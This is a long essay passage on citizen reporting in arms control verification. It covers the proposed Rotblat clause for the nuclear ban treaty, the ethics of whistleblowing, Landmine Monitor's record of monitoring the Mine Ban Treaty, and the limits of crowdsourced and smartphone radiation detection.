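In 2016 a UN working group on nuclear disarmament included citizen reporting in a list of possible verification measures. The list, as Mian, Patton and Glaser describe it, closely follows the wording of a summary of the Model Convention in *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015). The working group may well have taken the phrase from a summary like that one, so the list is weak evidence that governments were interested in the idea.

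The working group's report led to negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) called for a "Rotblat clause" that would require states to pass laws obliging all citizens to report possible banned activities and protecting those who did. They thought insiders would be especially useful for exposing weapons research. Some of that research, such as computer modelling of how high explosives affect a bomb's core, leaves very little for inspectors to find.

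Their article appeared in June, the month negotiators began their final three weeks of talks. The treaty they adopted on 7 July has no Rotblat clause. Its closest provision is Article 5, which requires each party to take "all appropriate legal, administrative and other measures", including criminal penalties, to prevent banned activities. A government could pass a reporting law under that article, but it does not have to.

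Nuclear secrecy does not explain this result well, because the nuclear-armed states stayed away. Mian and colleagues found that all but seven of the roughly 130 participating states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The clause would have exposed few nuclear secrets in the participating states, but also added little to the checks they already accepted. Proposing the clause late probably also hurt its chances. Some governments may also have disliked the precedent, since citizens allowed to override secrecy laws for one treaty might expect to do so for others.

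### The ban treaty's parties up to 2026

The 2017 treaty leaves most details of verification for later. A nuclear-armed state that joins before disarming must submit a legally binding plan, with deadlines, for eliminating its whole weapons programme, and an international authority would verify the elimination. By 2022 the parties had not chosen that authority.

Ritchie (2022), in *Constructing verification*, argues that verification is a political process that works best through cooperation and openness, with technical procedures in support. Sébastien Philippe and Zia Mian take a similar view in another chapter of the same UN volume. They want any nuclear-armed state that joins the treaty to put a Rotblat clause into its law, so that scientists and technicians from the old weapons programme can help show that the programme has ended. They trace the idea to 1946, when Szilard wanted such people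 to be "the chief guardians of the arrangement", a decade before Bohn's memorandum.

This version is easier to adopt because one state can do it without waiting for the rest, but it is also easier to undo. A government that sincerely wants to disarm gives its citizens little to report, so the law would matter mainly if a later government changed course, and that government could try to repeal it. Putting the clause into the disarmament plan as well would help, because the plan would bind the state internationally.

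No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so nobody has had to write such a plan. The parties agreed at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, to set up a scientific advisory group, which Mian later co-chaired. The Princeton workshop of 2023 included participants from the United Nations and took Rotblat's vision as its theme, but the workshop's report, *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, deals much more with satellite images and other open sources than with a legal duty to report.

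The parties are due to hold their first review conference in New York from the end of November 2026. Any of them may propose a reporting clause as an amendment. Two-thirds of the parties would have to vote for it, and it would bind only those that then ratified it.

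## Is it right to ask citizens to inform on their own government?

Any party that proposes a reporting clause for the 2017 treaty must decide how much to ask of citizens. The older plans usually combined three demands: citizens should be free to report a violation, somebody should protect them when they do, and the law should require them to report, with punishment in Bohn's version for those who don't. A government could accept the first demand and refuse the others. Someone may think it wrong to imprison the machinist whether or not she writes to the inspectorate.

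### Permission, protection and duty

Permitting citizens to report is the least demanding policy for everyone, because the government only has to stop punishing reports and nobody has to make one. Its supporters need to show only that telling an inspectorate about a banned weapon does not deserve punishment.

Protecting informants requires money, courts and sometimes a new home abroad. The simplest argument for doing so is that those who ask others to take a risk for the public's sake should share the burden. Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, argues that people who disclose state secrets should be protected because the public needs to learn of serious wrongdoing, not because anyone has a personal right to disclose. That reasoning would justify protecting even an informant motivated by greed, provided the report was true.

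Open countries often fail to provide this protection. According to Oxford Political Review's *Breaking Ranks* (2026), fewer than one in twenty claims under Britain's 1998 whistle-blowing law succeed, and about four in five Australian public servants who blow the whistle report harassment, dismissal or disciplinary action. Some of the British claims may have been weak, and neither figure is specific to weapons secrets. But people who know such secrets may have even less protection. Delmas (2015) notes in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that the American whistle-blower laws of 1989 and 2012 excluded intelligence staff.

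Punishing citizens for failing to report requires an argument that the state may punish silence, as well as an argument that silence is wrong. Delmas (2014), in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, defends a moral duty to report that can exist without a law. A person who ignored a public alert about a missing child, despite having useful information, would deserve blame even if the law did not require her to speak. Delmas thinks citizens have a duty to report to the authorities only if the act is genuinely wrong and the authorities are willing and able to deal with it. If the authorities are unwilling or unable, citizens should tell the public about serious government wrongdoing, even illegally, although the harm they would suffer can override this duty. A working inspectorate would give these citizens another body to report to.

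Ceva and Bocchiola (2018) argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* that individual dissent is sometimes praiseworthy but not obligatory, and that whistle-blowing is a duty when it is part of how an organisation accounts for itself to the public. Some countries already have roughly similar laws. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, countries that require people to report wrongdoing typically impose this duty on public officials. A treaty could likewise oblige the director of a missile laboratory to report violations, but not a neighbour who notices lorries at night. That would give up the idea of every citizen as an inspector, but it would still cover some of the people most likely to know of violations.

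### Loyalty to mankind and the government's promise

Rotblat thought that reporting would need a new kind of loyalty. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People owe loyalty to a group because it gives its members security.
2. A larger group that gives greater security has a stronger claim, which is why people put their nation before their trade union.
3. Nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, so everyone's security now depends on mankind as a whole.
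4. Loyalty to mankind therefore comes before loyalty to the nation when the two conflict.
5. Reporting a hidden nuclear weapon helps to protect mankind.
6. A citizen should therefore report one, even against her government's wishes.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because a nation protects its members through police, courts and an army, and mankind has no comparable institutions. Rotblat hoped that a stronger United Nations would provide them. The case for reporting may not need an argument about groups, since the chance to prevent millions of deaths is a good reason to report whatever one's loyalties.

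Loyalty to mankind also leaves open who should receive the information. Rotblat's examples of people punished for following their consciences include the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, Mordechai Vanunu, and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union. Someone who believes the world is safer when two rivals each have the bomb could cite the same loyalty to justify giving one rival's secrets to the other. A treaty makes the argument harder to misuse because it specifies which weapons are forbidden and who should receive the report.

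Rotblat's other argument is more modest and more convincing. He wrote that a reporting law would "simply mean the underwriting of an agreement entered into by the government". If a government has promised not to have a weapon, it can hardly complain when a citizen helps keep that promise. She is upholding her country's public commitment against a secret policy, so she does not have to put mankind before her country. A government that changes its mind can usually withdraw from the treaty openly.

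But the promise is a better argument that citizens may report violations than that they must. If a company breaks a contract, its clerk may be free to tell the customer, but that does not mean she must risk her safety to enforce the contract. The argument is also weaker if other countries imposed the treaty, as many Germans felt they had at Versailles.

### Betrayal and the habit of denunciation

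Police states have given informing a bad name. Delmas recounts that in Nazi Germany, ordinary citizens did more of the surveillance than the Gestapo, the secret police. They reported Jews who held hands with non-Jews and Germans who listened to foreign radio, often to settle petty grievances. The Soviet authorities set quotas for denunciations. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had roughly 170,000 to 190,000 unofficial informers, about one for every 90 inhabitants.

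Inspection by the people would be aimed at the state. Whether reporting is right also depends on what people report. Delmas argues that nobody has a duty to report a harmless act and that there may be a duty not to, but a hidden nuclear weapon is not harmless.

The two practices could still overlap. A secret police force would find Rotblat's register of scientists useful. Bohn's law against silence would be more dangerous, because it would give every government a new charge to bring against a troublesome engineer and a reason to question his family about what he knew. A law that only permitted and protected reporting would not create that charge, which is one of the best arguments for leaving out the penalty.

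Reporting may also feel like a betrayal of colleagues. Rotblat expected the stigma to disappear once the law approved of reporting, but people who lose their jobs when inspectors close a plant may resent the informant anyway. Clark and Sohn's rule would have required people to report all their information, including their colleagues' names. A narrower rule would help, because inspectors need to know which building to visit and what to look for, but usually do not need a list of everyone who works there.

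The charge of disloyalty to the country is easier to answer. Delmas argues that loyalty depends on a person's motives, which do not settle whether the act was right. Someone who dislikes her country can still expose a crime. A secrecy oath does not settle the matter either, since the weight of a promise depends partly on what it requires. Boot gives such oaths more weight because he sees promising to protect classified documents as different from promising to do something immoral, but he accepts that stronger reasons can outweigh the promise.

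### Secrets that voters have authorised

Another objection to disclosure in a democracy is that voters choose the officials who decide what to keep secret, but not the machinist who reveals it. Boot quotes the political theorist Rahul Sagar's complaint that unauthorised disclosures leave "vital decisions on matters of national security" to private individuals. Delmas calls such disclosure "political vigilantism", in which a person crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state uses its power. She also reports that Sissela Bok, who wrote an early philosophical study of secrecy, saw whistle-blowing as a form of dissent that includes an accusation.

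Boot and Delmas both think that disclosing state secrets to the public is ordinarily wrong in a democracy but sometimes justified. Delmas suggests three conditions:

- The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The person tries lawful channels first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
- She limits the harm, for example by removing the names of people whom the disclosure could endanger.

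Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, argues that one could presume whistle-blowing to be right just as well as presume it to be wrong, and that both presumptions are mistaken.

The voters' authorisation is also rather weak, because they let officials keep secrets in general but never approved hiding a particular missile. Legislators and judges are supposed to check such decisions for them. Yet according to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), Sagar himself concluded that both defer too much to the executive, and that whistle-blowing is the best way to monitor state secrecy. *The ethics of whistleblowing* (Bellaby, 2018) makes the related point that overseers who must keep an intelligence agency's secrets become another group the public cannot observe.

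Once a country has ratified a treaty banning a weapon, officials who secretly keep the weapon are defying a public decision. That decision has a stronger democratic claim than theirs because voters and legislators could debate it.

If the treaty also has a reporting clause, the citizen takes no power from elected officials, because the country has given her the right to report. Boot objects to disclosures to the public, and he expressly sets aside reports to proper oversight bodies. An inspectorate that the legislature had approved would be much like one of these. If the treaty has no reporting clause, the violation may still meet Delmas's first condition, but the citizen has to justify telling foreigners about it. Under either kind of treaty, she would have no right to send the inspectorate unrelated secrets, such as the patrol routes of lawful submarines.

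Delmas thinks undemocratic states have a weak claim, if any, to their subjects' respect for official secrecy. Reporting on such a state therefore needs less justification than reporting on a democracy, although it is also more dangerous.

### Who should bear the risk

Delmas holds that ordinary citizens have no moral duty to risk their lives to report a crime. But she accepts that civic duties such as military service can require serious sacrifices, so risk alone does not rule out a duty. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether the danger of dismissal or prison makes whistle-blowing more than duty requires.

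A duty to report is unfair in ways that military service usually is not. An army trains, equips and pays its conscripts, and usually spreads the burden over a large group. The risk of reporting falls on whoever happens to see an incriminating drawing, and an inspectorate abroad cannot protect that person. The inspectorate also might not act on the report, and a body with as little will to respond as the Allies had in the mid-1920s should not ask people to risk prison.

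The same clause would also demand the most from the people with the least protection. An engineer who reported a violation might lose her career in an open country and her life in a dictatorship. The treaty could impose the duty only where protection works, but it would then bind people mainly in the countries that are already easiest to watch. The fairest option seems to be to permit everyone to report and require it only of officials who have real protection, even though this would leave closed countries harder to check.

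Rewards raise a different question of fairness. The American government paid the banker Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million for exposing financial wrongdoing. Delmas argues that a person's motives do not affect whether she has a duty, and that money can offset the burden of fulfilling it. But a prize like Szilard's million dollars would tempt a poor worker more than a rich one, so the parties might in effect be paying poor people to take deadly risks. Refusing to pay them would not make reporting safer, but compensation for lost wages and moving costs would avoid most of the problem.

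The planners offered asylum largely to encourage reporting. If a treaty obliges someone to report, asylum is more like something the other parties owe her, because they asked for the information and benefit from it. They would owe it even if she had made an honest mistake. But they could not get everyone whom the police might punish in her place out of the country, and her parents and colleagues have not agreed to share the risk she can accept for herself.

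### An engineer who is not sure

Suppose an engineer at a valve factory receives an order for 200 valves that can withstand a corrosive gas used to enrich uranium. Ordinary chemical plants buy similar valves. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that these are for a secret enrichment plant, which would violate a treaty her country has ratified.

Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, describes the disclosure of official secrets as "a form of moral risk-taking" in *Just and Unjust Leaks*. The engineer's risk depends heavily on whom she tells. Let *p* be the chance that she is right, *B* the harm that a true report would prevent, and *C* the harm that a false one would cause. Leaving her own safety aside, reporting does more good than harm on average if:

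pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a false newspaper story would do a fifth as much harm as a true one would prevent. A citizen should then be more than about 17 per cent sure of her suspicion before she goes to a reporter. If an inspectorate would check her report quietly, so that a mistake would do only a fiftieth as much harm as a true report would prevent, about 2 per cent would be enough. At 10 per cent, she should tell the inspectorate but not the newspaper. The figures are invented, but they show why a confidential channel can justify reporting a weak suspicion. PEER's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* (2021) notes that a whistle-blower who is wrong about the details may still warn of a real threat.

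Boot gives a wartime example of the harm a public disclosure could do. Morton Seligman leaked decoded Japanese naval messages to a journalist, and the *Chicago Tribune* published a story from which Japan could have learned that the Americans had broken its code. Japan apparently did not notice. Boot concludes that nobody has a moral right to make misguided disclosures of this kind.

Under Delmas's conditions, the engineer would first ask her manager about the order, unless asking would be useless or would warn the people hiding the plant. If she then wrote to the inspectorate, she could give the order number and specifications without accusing anyone.

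Ceva and Mokrosinska (2022) argue in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* that members of a well-ordered society have a duty to help correct institutional failures when they come across information about them. The duty extends to suspected failures, so a citizen should not wait for proof before reporting. Other considerations, such as danger to someone's life, can outweigh it. Because the duty arises from membership of a particular society, it would more naturally lead a citizen to report to a national regulator than to foreign inspectors, unless the treaty had made the inspectorate part of the country's own system.

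*Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) takes the stricter view that disclosure should be a last resort. It also argues that responsibility varies with a person's role and power. The factory's director, who can question the customer and stop the order, would then bear more responsibility than the engineer. The engineer's own responsibility would grow if she learned more and kept supplying the valves.

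It would be unfair to punish an engineer for staying silent when she thought there was only a one-in-ten chance of a violation. A fair law would require proof that she knew of the violation and had a safe way to report it. In a dictatorship she would have no safe way. Counting only the harm a report could prevent ignores the danger to her, and would justify almost any risk to one engineer if it meant preventing a nuclear war. She may decide to take that risk, but the governments that would benefit should not make the decision for her.

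## Landmine Monitor and treaty monitoring by civil society

Landmine Monitor, a research network created by campaigners against landmines, collects public information about countries' mines and publishes it every year. It gives campaigners a way to check a treaty without first needing an insider to come forward at personal risk. Its researchers mostly study weapons programmes from outside, so they have few official secrets to reveal.

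### A treaty without inspectors

The Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997, bans antipersonnel mines, the kind that explode when a person touches or comes near them. A government that joins must immediately stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring these mines. It has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields.

The treaty set up no inspectorate. Article 7 requires each government to report every year on its own mines. Article 8 lets a government that suspects another of a violation ask it for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General. The parties can also vote to send a fact-finding mission, but apparently never have. Article 9 requires governments to punish banned acts under national law, but more than 50 still lacked adequate laws for this in 2025. The article does not require anyone to report a violation.

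Thailand used Article 8 in July 2025, after mines injured its soldiers near the Cambodian border. It accused Cambodia of laying new mines. Cambodia said the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border, but a British mine expert who saw photographs thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia replied formally in October. More than a year later, Landmine Monitor still had not confirmed who was right, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

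Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The campaign expected governments' own reports to be insufficient, and it created Landmine Monitor in June 1998, nine months before the treaty took effect. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the project as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime", but also says it is neither a technical verification system nor a formal inspection regime.

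### How the researchers work

The editorial team for the 2025 edition spent January to October updating country profiles and drafting chapters on subjects such as mine use, clearance and casualties. They compared governments' Article 7 reports with statements at treaty meetings, press reports, letters from ministries and material soldiers had posted online. The Monitor makes occasional field visits but does not send researchers into war zones. Governments can send corrections, and a committee of five organisations reviews the text with editors and campaign staff.

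The campaign published that edition on 1 December 2025, as governments gathered in Geneva for the treaty's annual meeting. Delegates therefore had the findings when they met the governments concerned.

The network is small for a global survey. More than a dozen researchers covered over 30 countries for the 2025 edition, with help from campaigners, whose organisations are active in more than 100 countries. The editors presumably rely more on documents and correspondence for countries without a researcher.

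Nine governments, the Holy See and private donors helped to pay for the work in 2025. The donor list gives no amounts. American money could pay for research on matters such as casualties and clearance, but not for the part on whether governments obey the ban. That part criticised the United States for sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. The restriction kept American money away from the most sensitive findings, but a monitor that relies on governments for funds could still lose funding if it offended several of them at once.

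The newest edition of Landmine Monitor came out on 24 November 2026. It runs to 200 pages and counts 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), an announcement by one of the campaign's founders. These figures can change greatly as records arrive. In June, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar, but the November edition counted 1,891.

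### What happened after accusations

In May 2009 a mine killed seven Turkish soldiers in Hakkari province. The government blamed the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. According to Geneva Call's *New allegations on mine use by the Turkish armed forces*, a former gendarmerie officer then claimed that Turkish forces had laid the mine and made him blame the PKK. The newspaper *Taraf* also published what appeared to be an official document recording that troops had laid mines in a neighbouring province that April.

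The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (2010) raised the matter at a treaty meeting in June 2010 and called it the most serious and credible allegation it had seen against the armed forces of a member state. Turkey made its first public statement on the case at the meeting and said it was investigating.

A military court later sentenced Brigadier General Zeki Es to six years and eight months in prison over the deaths of the Turkish soldiers in Hakkari, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish commander jailed for blast that killed seven soldiers*. The charge was causing death by negligence, so the verdict did not establish that Turkey had broken the treaty. A year after an appeal court upheld the sentence, he still had not surrendered, according to Benli's *Turkish military issues arrest warrant for convicted retired general*.

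The Turkish case still depended on insiders, since the main evidence was an officer's account and what seems to have been a leaked document. The campaigners contributed by taking that evidence to a meeting where Turkey was expected to answer. They could not have protected the officer or offered him asylum.

Yemen's violation became known largely through people who lived nearby. In 2011, during the uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh, his Republican Guard laid thousands of mines around its camps at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital. A Yemeni rights group, a foreign journalist and Human Rights Watch each gathered evidence there. By April 2014 the mines had killed at least two civilians and wounded 20.

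The campaign wrote to Yemeni ministries about the evidence in 2013. Yemen replied that it was "very worried" and promised an official investigation. That November the prime minister's office admitted a "violation" of the treaty, the first time a member had admitted using antipersonnel mines. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* reports that in March 2014 Yemen submitted a plan for clearing the mines, and in June it said that military prosecutors had opened an inquiry. Houthi rebels seized Bani Jarmooz at about the same time. In October 2016 a treaty committee was still asking Yemen for news of the inquiry.

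The admission was easier because Saleh had already fallen, so the new government was admitting to what its predecessor's troops had done. Boris Yeltsin was in a similar position when he acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme. Neither case shows that publicity can make a government admit to something it is still doing.

Missed deadlines were easier to document because governments had reported their own stocks. Belarus, Greece and Turkey missed their March 2008 deadlines for destroying stockpiled mines, and Ukraine missed its deadline in June 2010. Human Rights Watch accepted in December 2010 that none of the four was breaking the treaty wilfully, but it kept raising their cases at meetings. Turkey finished in 2011, after destroying nearly three million mines, and Belarus finished later.

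Greece has taken much longer. Legal and financial complications stalled its destruction work for most of 2010. It began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, and in June 2025 Human Rights Watch urged it to report how many had been destroyed as well as how many it had shipped. By that December, according to Anadolu's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*, Greece had shipped more than 260,000 mines and had destroyed over 81,000 in five months. Greece and Ukraine together still held about 3.6 million. Seventeen years of criticism had kept the subject on the agenda, but destroying the mines also required contracts, money and a factory that could take them apart.

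### Does monitoring make states comply?

The treaty's overall record is good. By 2026, 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The Monitor regards Yemen's use of mines in 2011 as the first confirmed use by a member, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to monitoring. Most governments that joined were ready to give up mines, and many received help with destroying them. The Monitor has followed every member from the start, so there is no unmonitored group for comparison. The cases of Turkey and Yemen support the narrower conclusion that public accusations can get a government to respond if it still wants other governments to think it obeys the treaty.

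Research on human rights gives mixed support for the idea that publicity changes behaviour. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and found that governments criticised for abuses often reduced some of them while continuing or increasing others. But in *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to criminalise human trafficking once the United States included them in its annual trafficking reports. The American government could back its reports with sanctions, however, and passing a law is easier to observe than giving up a hidden weapon. Landmine Monitor cannot impose sanctions and has to persuade governments to act on what it finds.

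### Other weapons and the limits of public evidence

Campaigners used the same staff and methods to monitor cluster munitions, which scatter many bomblets over a wide area. Cluster Munition Monitor first appeared in 2010, the year the treaty banning these weapons took effect. The method transfers well because cluster munitions also leave evidence on the ground. People can photograph unexploded bomblets where they fell and identify the type.

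Biological weapons programmes offer much less to photograph than landmines do. Non-governmental organisations set up the BioWeapons Prevention Project in the early 2000s, after governments failed to agree on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Its *BioWeapons Monitor* described countries' laws, high-security laboratories, biodefence work and official declarations. Such reporting can show where a government is less open than it promised to be. But a list of laboratories would have recorded many of Biopreparat's institutes as civilian, and it would have taken an insider like Vladimir Pasechnik to recognise the weapons work there.

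Norwegian People's Aid, which also clears mines, has published the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* since 2018. The Monitor compares every state's conduct with the prohibitions in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whether or not the state has joined. Much of this conduct is public, such as hosting another country's nuclear weapons or endorsing their use in an alliance's strategy. Its researchers have to use outside estimates of the size of arsenals, and they have no way to find the few hidden warheads that worried Joseph Rotblat.

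Secrecy can defeat this kind of monitoring even with mines. Yemen reported in 2002 that it had destroyed its stockpile, but in November 2006 people converting an old military warehouse into a tourist site found another 30,000 mines. After 2013, fighters there used several types of mine that the country had never declared. The Monitor concluded that either the 2002 declaration was wrong or somebody had brought in mines since then. It could raise this question only because the mines were already in the ground, whereas a nuclear inspectorate would need to find the weapons long before anyone used them.

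### When governments leave openly

Five countries near or bordering Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, the first members to do so. They said the threat from Russia had grown. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a government gives notice, unless the country is at war by then.

| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Reported plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None reported |
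| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | To make one million, starting in 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | To buy almost 15 million from Polish firms |

These governments broke no rule by leaving, so the Monitor had no violation to expose, but it could still test their reasons. The 2025 edition reported that Latvia's armed forces had advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and that the commander of Estonia's forces had told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no military need to leave. Finland's military had written in 2022 that it did not see antipersonnel mines as critical. The defence ministers answered that the region's security had fundamentally deteriorated. The campaign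 collected more than 80,000 signatures against the withdrawals, and 101 Nobel laureates expressed concern about the renewed danger from mines, but all five countries left. The Monitor described the other members' public reaction as "relatively muted".

The departures also reduced the information monitors receive, because former members no longer have to submit annual reports under the treaty. Researchers can still study parliamentary debates, budgets and contracts, and they have long experience of covering countries that never joined. Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. Nearly all of Poland's NATO allies still belong to the treaty, and any member that accepted the mines would be violating it. Monitors who tracked Polish exports might therefore find violations by countries that had stayed in the treaty.

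Ukraine tried to stop obeying the treaty without leaving it. In June 2025 it told other members that it was complying and was investigating reports that its forces had used antipersonnel mines. On 18 July it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of its war with Russia, which had laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The Monitor had already collected posts by Ukrainian soldiers that pointed to mine use. By 2026 it was reporting that Ukraine was using and making mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones.

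Ukraine defended its suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty by arguing that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can sometimes justify suspending a treaty. The Monitor replied that this rule does not apply in armed conflict, citing Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. That seems too strong, since Article 73 leaves open how war affects treaties. The Monitor's better argument comes from the Mine Ban Treaty itself, which forbids mines "under any circumstances" and does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, other members took the same view of the suspension at their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend.

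## Crowdsourcing, smartphones and open sources since 2010

Landmine Monitor depends on a small group of trained researchers. In the early 2010s the US State Department asked whether millions of untrained people with phones could also help check compliance with arms treaties.

Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, raised the idea of public help with verifying disarmament in *From the Manhattan Project to the Cloud* (2011), a lecture at Stanford University. She thought the public could collect new evidence and analysts could study what people had already put online. Satellites were expensive, and public information might show where to point them. In 2012 she suggested linking the motion sensors in tablets into a network that could detect nuclear tests.

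### The State Department's challenge

On 28 August 2012 the US State Department opened a public competition on the question "How Can the Crowd Support Arms Control Transparency Efforts?" (Gottemoeller, *Mobilizing American Ingenuity To Strengthen National Security*, 2012). American citizens and permanent residents could enter until 26 October, and the prizes totalled $10,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials were interested in ideas such as phone apps for inspectors and new ways to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists.

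The State Department's Innovation in Arms Control Challenge drew more than 500 entries, according to Middlebury's *MIIS Student Wins National Innovation in Arms Control Challenge*. In March 2013 the department awarded the $5,000 first prize to Lovely Umayam, a graduate student at Monterey, for Bombshelltoe, a website that explained nuclear policy through popular culture. Nextgov's *State Department Awards Website Where Nukes Meet Pop Culture* (2013) mentions Godzilla, *Dr. Strangelove* and "The Simpsons".

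The two runners-up were closer to verification. Allan Childers proposed a phone app that rewarded people for sharing information about arms agreements. Rudolph Mappus proposed a game in which experts would post tasks for particular places and players would complete them with their phones. Neither appears to have become part of any treaty's verification. Bombshelltoe lasted and grew into an arts and policy group. It could not detect a violation, but it may have taught people that arms treaties exist, which Biopreparat's scientists claimed not to know.

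### Ten balloons and a hidden missile

Gottemoeller's main evidence that crowds can find things was a contest held in December 2009 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA moored ten red balloons in parks around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found them all in 8 hours and 52 minutes. Gottemoeller put the number of participants at 2 million, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives about 350,000.

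MIT's team won by paying people to recruit others. It promised $2,000 to whoever found a balloon, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. The payments for one balloon totaled less than $4,000 however long the chain was, so the prize covered all ten.

The balloon contest and a harder one in March 2012 were both much easier than finding a missile that a government is hiding. The balloons were more than two metres wide and visible from roads, everyone knew that there were ten, and nobody risked prison for reporting one. In the 2012 contest, players had to find and photograph five volunteers posing as suspects in five cities in North America and Europe, and the winning team found three.

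Gottemoeller wanted to use the method in a "public verification challenge". A government that had given up most of its nuclear weapons would invite its own citizens to look for hidden missiles or reactors, under international supervision, to show that there were none. She acknowledged that the government might rig the search and that citizens might miss things in caves or deep tunnels.

A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to find any weapons that were there. Suppose other countries think there is a 20 per cent chance that a government has hidden missiles. If the public would find such missiles half the time, an unsuccessful search should lower that figure to about 11 per cent. If the missiles are probably underground and the public would find them only 5 per cent of the time, the figure should fall only to about 19 per cent. Leo Szilard's game, in which committees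 hid real weapons for the public to find, would have measured this success rate, but Gottemoeller's version would do so only if the organisers also hid decoys.

### What a phone can detect

A phone camera can detect gamma rays, the penetrating radiation that many radioactive materials give off. The user covers the lens to keep out light. A gamma ray that hits the sensor can knock an electron loose, and that electron frees others along its path. The freed electrons show up as bright pixels in an otherwise dark picture. An app such as CellRAD, built by a group at the Idaho National Laboratory, counts these pixels. The Register (2014) reports that the method cannot measure the energy of each ray, because the sensor does not stop the rays. The phone therefore cannot tell plutonium from caesium used in hospitals.

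*Test GammaPix Radiation Detection Software with Smartphones* (Cui, Gomera and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of a similar app on eight phone cameras at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The researchers measured the radiation in millirem per hour, a unit in which natural background is around 0.01.

| True level (millirem per hour) | Cameras that gave a reading | Range of readings |
|---:|---:|---:|
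| 1 | 2 of 8 | 2.3 to 7.6 |
| 2.5 | 3 of 8 | 9.1 to 16.9 |
| 10 | 7 of 8 | 0.4 to 72.5 |
| 100 | 8 of 8 | 4 to 783 |

Calibrating each model would correct much of the inaccuracy, but not the poor sensitivity. Most of the cameras registered nothing until radiation reached several hundred times the natural background. The Brookhaven group concluded that the app might not be suitable for nonproliferation alerts.

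Distance makes detection even harder, because radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance. A source that gives 10 millirem per hour at 10 centimetres gives 0.1 at one metre and 0.001 at ten metres, a tenth of the natural background. A phone that could just detect the source at 10 centimetres would not detect it from across a room.

Purpose-built radiation detectors do much better than phone cameras. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, took a portable germanium detector aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and found uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in a warhead inside its launch tube. They thought they could probably have identified both from 4 metres away. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990), in *Detecting nuclear warheads*, estimated that neutron or gamma counters could detect most unshielded warheads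 from tens of metres away. Plutonium emits neutrons as well as gamma rays, but phone cameras are insensitive to neutrons.

Fallout is far easier to detect than a warhead because its atoms decay much faster. Caesium-137, a major part of the fallout from a reactor accident, has a half-life of about 30 years, compared with about 24,000 years for plutonium-239 and 700 million for uranium-235. Atom for atom, caesium decays about 800 times as often as the plutonium and more than 20 million times as often as the uranium. Fallout also lies in the open over large areas, whereas a warhead's compact heavy metal absorbs much of its own radiation, and a government can put more metal around it. Half a centimetre of lead weakens the main gamma ray from uranium-235 more than 800-fold, and a shell that thick around a ball 20 centimetres wide weighs only about 7.5 kilograms. Plutonium's gamma rays are harder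 to block, and its neutrons need a different kind of shield.

### Safecast and the case for billions of detectors

Volunteers started Safecast after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, when many people in Japan wanted to know how much fallout had reached their streets. They carried Geiger counters with GPS, often in cars, and put the measurements on a public map. By 2014 they had collected more than 4 million readings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative called it the world's largest radiation monitoring project and thought such a network might help to detect a secret nuclear event.

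That could work for an event that released radioactive material, such as a leak or an above-ground test. Safecast's success is weak evidence that volunteers could find warheads, because its volunteers used purpose-built detectors to measure strong contamination outdoors, in a country where they could publish the results.

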